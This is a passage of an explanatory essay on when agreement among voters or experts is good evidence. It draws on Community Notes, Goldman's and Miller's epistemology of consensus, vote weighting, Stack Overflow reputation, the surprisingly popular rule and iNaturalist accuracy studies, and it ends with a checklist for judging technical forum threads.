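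A few very active people may also have a disproportionate effect. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reaches this conclusion using records up to December 2025, which contain about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people, an average of around 140 each.

### Agreement across sides is not truth

The model selects notes that raters on both sides find helpful, but such notes can be false. Suppose that 85 per cent of raters on each side accept the same popular myth. With an overall mean of 0.2, a note that repeats the myth has a helpfulness of 0.65 and appears. Bridging removes only the errors that divide the two sides. Programmers' votes have the same weakness when the voters all learned from the same outdated manual.

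X also withholds many accurate notes on politically sensitive subjects because they never win enough support from both sides, according to research that Chuai and colleagues cite. Suppose that 95 per cent of one side and 15 per cent of the other approve an accurate note. Its helpfulness is 0.35, so readers never see it. The more firmly one side denies a fact, the less likely X is to display a note stating it. This is reasonable for a system that puts avoiding errors ahead of showing every accurate note, but it means that the absence of a note is weak evidence about whether a contested claim is true.

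The model also measures only one kind of disagreement. X gives each person a single viewpoint number to avoid reading too much into limited data, and expects to add more as the data grow, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Suppose the scale mostly separates the American left from the American right, and a false note concerns a dispute between two other countries. Raters at both ends of the scale may approve the note, and the model will count this as broad agreement even if everyone from one of those countries objects. Allen and colleagues raise a similar worry about their panels, which worked in a country with two parties of roughly equal size. They caution that in a crowd elsewhere, a majority could certify falsehoods about a small minority.

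## When agreement among informed people is good evidence

Bridging rules out the possibility that a majority was voting for its own side. But its members may still have all copied one person, or all run the same uninformative test. Most readers of a technical thread can't check the answer themselves, so they have to judge the support by how it came about.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two self-described experts contradict each other and knows too little about the subject to tell who is right. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can still use: the arguments on each side, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two people's expertise (such as degrees), their interests and biases, and their track records. On a technical site, a vote score is evidence of agreement and a reputation score is a kind of appraisal.

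A hypothetical thread can help test the conditions that philosophers have proposed. Someone asks whether a database returns rows in the order they were added if the query doesn't specify an order. The top answer is yes, which is wrong because the standard for SQL, the query language, doesn't guarantee any order, and a database may return rows in whatever order is quickest to read. But rows in a small, new table usually do come back in the order they were added, so the answer looks right to anyone who tries it.

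### What another supporter adds

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however often the guru is right. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better evidence than hearing it from one if all four got it from the same source.

The argument uses the odds that a claim is true. Suppose that X and Y both endorse the claim. Once we have taken X's opinion into account, Y's endorsement multiplies the odds by

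P(Y endorses, given that X does and the claim is true) / P(Y endorses, given that X does and the claim is false)

Y's agreement with X is evidence that X is right only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y always follows X, both probabilities are 1, and Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The odds also stay the same if Y follows X 80 per cent of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

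Suppose X endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, X's endorsement raises the odds that it is true to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If Y endorses 90 per cent of the true claims X endorses but only 30 per cent of the false ones, Y's endorsement raises the odds further to 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. If a hundred people instead endorse 90 per cent of whatever X endorses, true or false, their agreement leaves the probability at 80 per cent.

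Goldman describes two ways that Y's agreement with X can add evidence for a claim. Y can reach the claim independently of X, as a separate eyewitness would. Or Y can listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and find that those objections fail.

Agreement is good evidence for a claim when each supporter would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. In the database thread, forty readers independently run the query on a small table, see the rows in order and upvote. They would have seen the same result whether or not the database guaranteed the order, so their upvotes add no evidence that it does. Editing some old rows and running the query again is a better test, because the order may change if it isn't guaranteed.

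A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one. Goldman says that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them if, as he assumes, creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing to the contrary may treat experts as independent and simply count them. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. His view seems safer when the people who agree are programmers who learned a library from the same manual.

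### Copying, checking and predictable agreement

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady agrees that novices often go wrong by counting experts, but denies Goldman's principle that dependent opinions never add evidence. He argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, and offers a qualified defence of counting experts. He also uses information cascades to show what is right in the principle.

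Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, took the argument further in 2013. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) explains it with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the papers of three classmates, all equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the opposite one, but the cheat saw Chad copy from Beth. It seems obvious that the cheat should give Chad's answer no weight.

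Lackey replies that the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied. If Chad checked Beth's reasoning first, Beth's answer has passed a test that Anna's has not. If he only considered whether Beth was good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is. If he copied blindly, his answer adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality rather than to dependence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe a milder kind of dependence, in which two experts separately read the same new book and accept its claim. Although both rely on the book, a novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than a novice who hears from only one of them.

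In the database thread, someone may upvote an answer without testing it because they recognise its author as a developer of the database. That vote is useful to readers who don't recognise the name. This seems consistent with Goldman's ratio, since a voter who prefers to follow reliable people will agree with true answers more often than with false ones. But a reader who already knows the author learns nothing new from the vote.

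Barnett accepts much of Lackey's argument but thinks that dependence still matters, and gives an example in which nobody copies anyone else. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people tell it by how the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that one chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. The chicken could easily be either, because one of the two methods has failed and nothing indicates which.

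Barnett concludes that when we could have predicted people's agreement with certainty, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one person's belief. Anyone who knows one strut-watcher's verdict knows all the others. The same is true of the forty database users, who ran the same query on the same sort of table. But someone who votes by tossing a coin is unpredictable and still adds no evidence, so Goldman's condition must hold too.

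### Knowledge or mere agreement

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller asks what best explains agreement across a whole group, instead of considering one supporter at a time. The members may know the truth, they may have been lucky, or misleading evidence or a shared bias may have fooled them all. They may also have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought that the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

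Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when a consensus meets three conditions, each of which is a matter of degree.

Social calibration requires the members to mean the same thing and use the same standards of evidence. Miller's example of failure is a 1994 United Nations conference on population, where delegates agreed on a text but could interpret its key terms, such as "reproductive rights", differently. In the database thread, some people upvote "yes" because rows usually come back in order, which is true of small tables. Others upvote it because they think the database guarantees the order, which is false. The site counts their votes together, although they have endorsed different claims. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *false majorities* argues that such a majority deserves some weight even when its members' reasons conflict, because studying a subject presumably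 improves people's intuitions. That may be true of experts, but it is doubtful for readers who have each run one query.

Apparent consilience requires that several kinds of evidence support the same claim and that nobody ignores evidence against it. The top answer in the thread fails this test because its only support is a quick trial on a small table, and the SQL standard contradicts it. The standard, the database's manual and trials on busy tables all support the correct answer.

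Social diversity requires the members to have different backgrounds and interests. Miller asks us to imagine that several kinds of study all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that we then learn tobacco companies supported every one of them. The funding gives us another explanation for the agreement. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company funding, though companies may also have chosen to fund studies of the more promising drugs. On a technical forum, the condition fails if the people praising a library work for the company that sells it. It can also fail without any conflict of interest, since if everyone in the database thread uses the same product, they may mistake its behaviour for a general rule.

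Without these conditions, a large and varied group is not enough to make agreement good evidence. According to Miller, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker thinks that a large, uncoerced and mixed group is unlikely to agree unless its members know the truth. Miller's counterexample is that for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess stomach acid causes peptic ulcers, although bacteria cause many of them. An influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the bacterial theory, physiologists thought that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking. These influences had little to do with each other, but they all led doctors toward the acid theory.

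Miller also objects to Goldman's emphasis on independence, since people who discuss a problem and divide up the work often do better than people working alone. Suppose ten people each check a different part of a long proof and accept one another's reports. Their final opinions depend on each other almost completely, yet the proof is probably sound. Both views can be right here. The group's verdict is well supported because every part was checked, but a reader who hears it from one member learns little more by hearing it from the other nine.

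A consensus can be good evidence even when a few people dissent. Miller imagines 100 people who each have a 95 per cent chance of believing a true claim. The chance that all 100 believe it is under 1 per cent, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97 per cent. A few downvotes on a popular answer are therefore not a reason by themselves to doubt it. A downvote with a specific objection matters more, because the objection may reveal evidence that the supporters have overlooked.

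### Counting unequal voters

Stack Overflow gives a database developer and a first-year student one vote each. In Condorcet's model, each vote multiplies or divides the odds by c/(1 − c), so voters who differ in competence have different multipliers. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the site should give each voter a weight of

log( c/(1 − c) )

and subtract the weights of the downvoters from those of the upvoters. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that this is the best way for independent voters to choose between two options that are equally likely at the start.

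| Competence | Weight | Number of voters with competence 0.6 who would balance it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.41 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

One voter who is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs five opponents who are each right 60 per cent of the time, but not six. The expert's vote multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 9, while five opposing votes divide them by 7.6 and six divide them by 11.4. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is right 40 per cent of the time gets a negative weight, because their support is a reason to doubt the answer.

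Weighting votes can also keep weaker voters from making a small, skilled group less reliable. In the earlier example, adding ten readers with competence 0.6 to five with competence 0.9 lowered the group's reliability from 99 to 96 per cent. With the best weights, reliability stays at 99 per cent.

The formula assumes that votes are independent, and it can go badly wrong when they aren't. Suppose one developer with competence 0.99 downvotes the false database answer and the forty readers, each with competence 0.6, upvote it. The readers' combined weight is 16.2 against the developer's 4.6, so the wrong answer wins. But the forty all ran the same test, so their votes should count as roughly one, with a weight of 0.41, and the developer should win. A site therefore needs to identify which votes rest on the same evidence before it weights voters by skill.

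### Reputation as a stand-in for competence

A site would also need to know each voter's competence, and the obvious substitute is reputation. In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, Wang, German and colleagues (2021) used data from March 2017 to examine how 93,053 users with at least 1,000 points had earned them.

Of the users, 78.5 per cent had earned most of their points from upvotes on their answers, and 13.8 per cent from upvotes on their questions. A popular question may only show that many people have the same problem. One user had 38,202 points, 89 per cent of them from a single question. At the time, an upvote on a question earned 5 points. Stack Overflow raised this to 10 in 2019, which must have increased the share of users who owe their reputation to questions.

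Points were also spread very unevenly across answers. The typical user posted 60 answers. The best one supplied 12 per cent of that user's reputation, and 35 per cent of the answers earned nothing. Since busy pages attract more votes, a high reputation may reflect one early answer to a common question.

Reputation is more informative at the top of the scale, where a larger share of a user's points comes from answers. Wang and colleagues found that this share rises with a user's total until about 40,000 points and then levels off, but they didn't measure whether the answers were correct. They also propose a "v-index", the largest number v such that the user has v answers with at least v upvotes each. One lucky answer can't raise it much, but users who reliably write popular insecure code will still have a high v-index because it counts votes.

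Reputation also covers every subject, which probably helps explain why high-reputation users posted insecure code. It would be better to weight votes on a database question by each voter's score on database questions, though herding and position bias would still affect those scores.

Goldman thinks experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence, and explains how novices can check them. Ordinary people today can't tell whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in the next century, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and see. So everyone may eventually be able to check an expert's earlier predictions. A forum user who correctly predicted two years ago that a library would drop a feature has this kind of record, and it doesn't depend on votes.

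### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a rule that can find the right answer even when most people are wrong, without any information about who is competent. In their best-known example, many people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

Under the rule, each person says whether the statement is true and predicts what share of other people will say it is. The rule treats the answer that turns out to be more popular than predicted as the correct one. People who wrongly say yes tend to expect almost everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to say yes, because they understand the mistake. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore too high, and "no" is surprisingly popular.

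A numerical example shows why this works. Suppose that 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 per cent say yes if it is not. Everyone knows both figures and starts out 70 per cent sure that Philadelphia is the capital. Those who then lean towards yes become 76 per cent sure and predict that 84 per cent of people will say yes. Those who lean towards no become 40 per cent sure and predict 75 per cent. The average prediction is 81 per cent, but only 65 per cent say yes, so "no" gets 35 per cent of the votes when people expected 19.

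The rule can also favour the majority. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90 per cent would say yes, which is more than anyone predicted. Every prediction lies between 65 and 90 per cent, because people are unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital, so the true answer always gets a larger share of the vote than predicted.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Across 490 questions, it made about 21 per cent fewer errors than a simple majority. If the majority were wrong on 30 of 100 questions, for example, the rule would be wrong on about 24.

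The rule could help with the false database answer. People who know the SQL standard also know that a quick trial misleads most users, so they would predict many votes for the wrong answer. But the rule works only if enough voters know the truth. If every voter learned from the same outdated manual, nobody would know enough to make the right answer surprisingly popular.

The rule also fails when people misjudge what others think. If 10 per cent of voters believe a myth and people guess on average that 5 per cent do, the myth is surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it. A faction that knew the rule could cause this deliberately by predicting low support for its own answer. Comment sites don't ask voters to predict anything, so readers can't apply the rule to existing threads.

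### Species labels on iNaturalist

On iNaturalist, people post photographs or sound recordings of wild plants and animals, and other users identify the species. A record becomes "Research Grade" when it has basic details such as a date and a place, at least two people have identified the organism, and more than two thirds of them agree on the species. The person who posted the record counts as one of the identifiers, so one other person can be enough.

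Identification on iNaturalist comes closer to the conditions above than voting on comments does. An identification states a claim instead of expressing approval, so calibration is good. People usually identify what they know, they can withdraw an identification, and few have a stake in the answer. Independence is weaker, because identifiers see each other's suggestions and the site's software also proposes names. In the comments on iNaturalist's plan for its accuracy experiments, one user complained that beginners often accept names that others suggest for their photographs. A beginner who does this is a non-discriminating reflector, and their agreement can be enough to make the label Research Grade.

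In 2024, iNaturalist staff ran four experiments to measure accuracy. In each, they drew a random sample of observations and asked experienced users (validators) to identify them again. Validators had to have made at least three "improving" identifications of the species or group in question, meaning they were the first to suggest a name that others later accepted. Staff then compared the validators' identifications with each observation's existing label and marked the label correct, incorrect or uncertain.

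| Experiment | Observations in the sample | Research Grade labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 95% |
| February | 1,000 | 97% |
| March | 10,000 | 95% |
| May | 10,000 | 95% |

In January, 887 of the 1,232 people invited took part, and each observation had about four validators. According to iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!*, 3 per cent of the Research Grade labels were uncertain and 2 per cent were incorrect. The table counts uncertain labels as not correct, so its percentages may be slightly too low.

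iNaturalist reported that in February, 97 per cent of Research Grade labels were correct, compared with 79 per cent of those that still needed identification. Agreement was therefore a useful sign of correctness, but it may not have caused the whole difference, because easy species are likely to get a second identification sooner. Some of the labels not counted as correct were uncertain rather than wrong.

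The average hides large differences between groups. Much of the data consists of common species that are easy to recognise, such as mallards and monarch butterflies. For common European fungi, iNaturalist (2024) found only 81 per cent of Research Grade labels correct, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 68 to 91. Many fungi are hard to identify without a microscope, so the photograph may not contain the evidence identifiers need, and more agreement can't add it. According to iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024), the samples of rare species were too small for confident estimates, even with 12,464 Research Grade observations from all four experiments.

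A staff member confirmed that the validators could see the earlier identifications. Staff argued that this doesn't matter if validators are skilled, and saw no reason to expect their mistakes to inflate the estimate. The second claim is doubtful because an unsure validator may accept the existing name, which makes a wrong label look right. If 90 per cent of labels were correct and validators accepted half of the wrong ones, the estimated accuracy would be 95 per cent. Validators disagreed with each other on only 1 to 2 per cent of observations, but this is weak reassurance because they could see each other's answers too. They had also qualified by making identifications that the community accepted, so they may share its misconceptions.

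A review in Western Australia drew on more outside expertise, with about 50 experts examining more than 10,000 plant records from three areas with many local species. Thomas Mesaglio and colleagues published the results in 2025, and Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia* reports them. According to the organiser's forum post, *Identification accuracy*, the experts included professional taxonomists and botanists as well as skilled amateurs and herbarium volunteers. About 7,000 of the records already had a species label, and 92 per cent of those labels were correct. The figure was 97 per cent for Research Grade records and 88 per cent for the rest.

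The experts' results agree well with iNaturalist's own estimates, even though the plants were from a region with many species found nowhere else. This makes it less likely that the 95 per cent figure came mainly from validators deferring to one another. But the experts added their identifications on the site, where earlier names are normally visible, so their review probably wasn't blind either.

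Of the wrong labels, 83 per cent named another species in the same genus. About 1 per cent of sundew labels were wrong, compared with 28.9 per cent of labels in the genus *Geleznowia*. Botanists recognised only one species in that genus until 2020 and now recognise seven. Identifiers had agreed on a name that was right when they learned it, and the people who upvoted node-inspector may also have relied on knowledge that was once correct.

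### A checklist for reading a thread

Readers who can follow the whole argument for an answer need the votes much less. Someone who fully knows the arguments has little left to learn from authority, according to a line quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *argument screens off authority*. The table lists the signs other readers can look for. The most valuable is a supporter who describes a test that a wrong answer would have failed.

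| Condition | What to check in the thread |
|---|---|
| Voters can tell right from wrong | Would an ordinary trial expose a wrong answer? If the question concerns security, rare inputs or heavy use, the score says little about those risks. |
| Supporters would have been less likely to agree if the answer were false | Do commenters say what they tested, or only thank the author? |
| The supporters' agreement was not predictable | Did they all run the same test, read the same manual or follow the same person? If so, count them as one. |
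| Everyone means the same thing (calibration) | Does the answer hold always or usually, and for which version? Do the supporters seem to agree on this? |
| Different kinds of evidence agree (consilience) | Do the documentation, the source code and people's trials all support the answer? Open the hidden comments and look for an objection that nobody has answered. |
| Supporters have different interests (diversity) | Do they work for the company whose product they recommend, or belong to one camp? |
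| Skilled voters deserve more weight | Has the author or critic answered many questions on this subject? A high total reputation is not enough. |
| The evidence is still current | When did the answer get its votes, and has the software or the accepted terminology changed since? |
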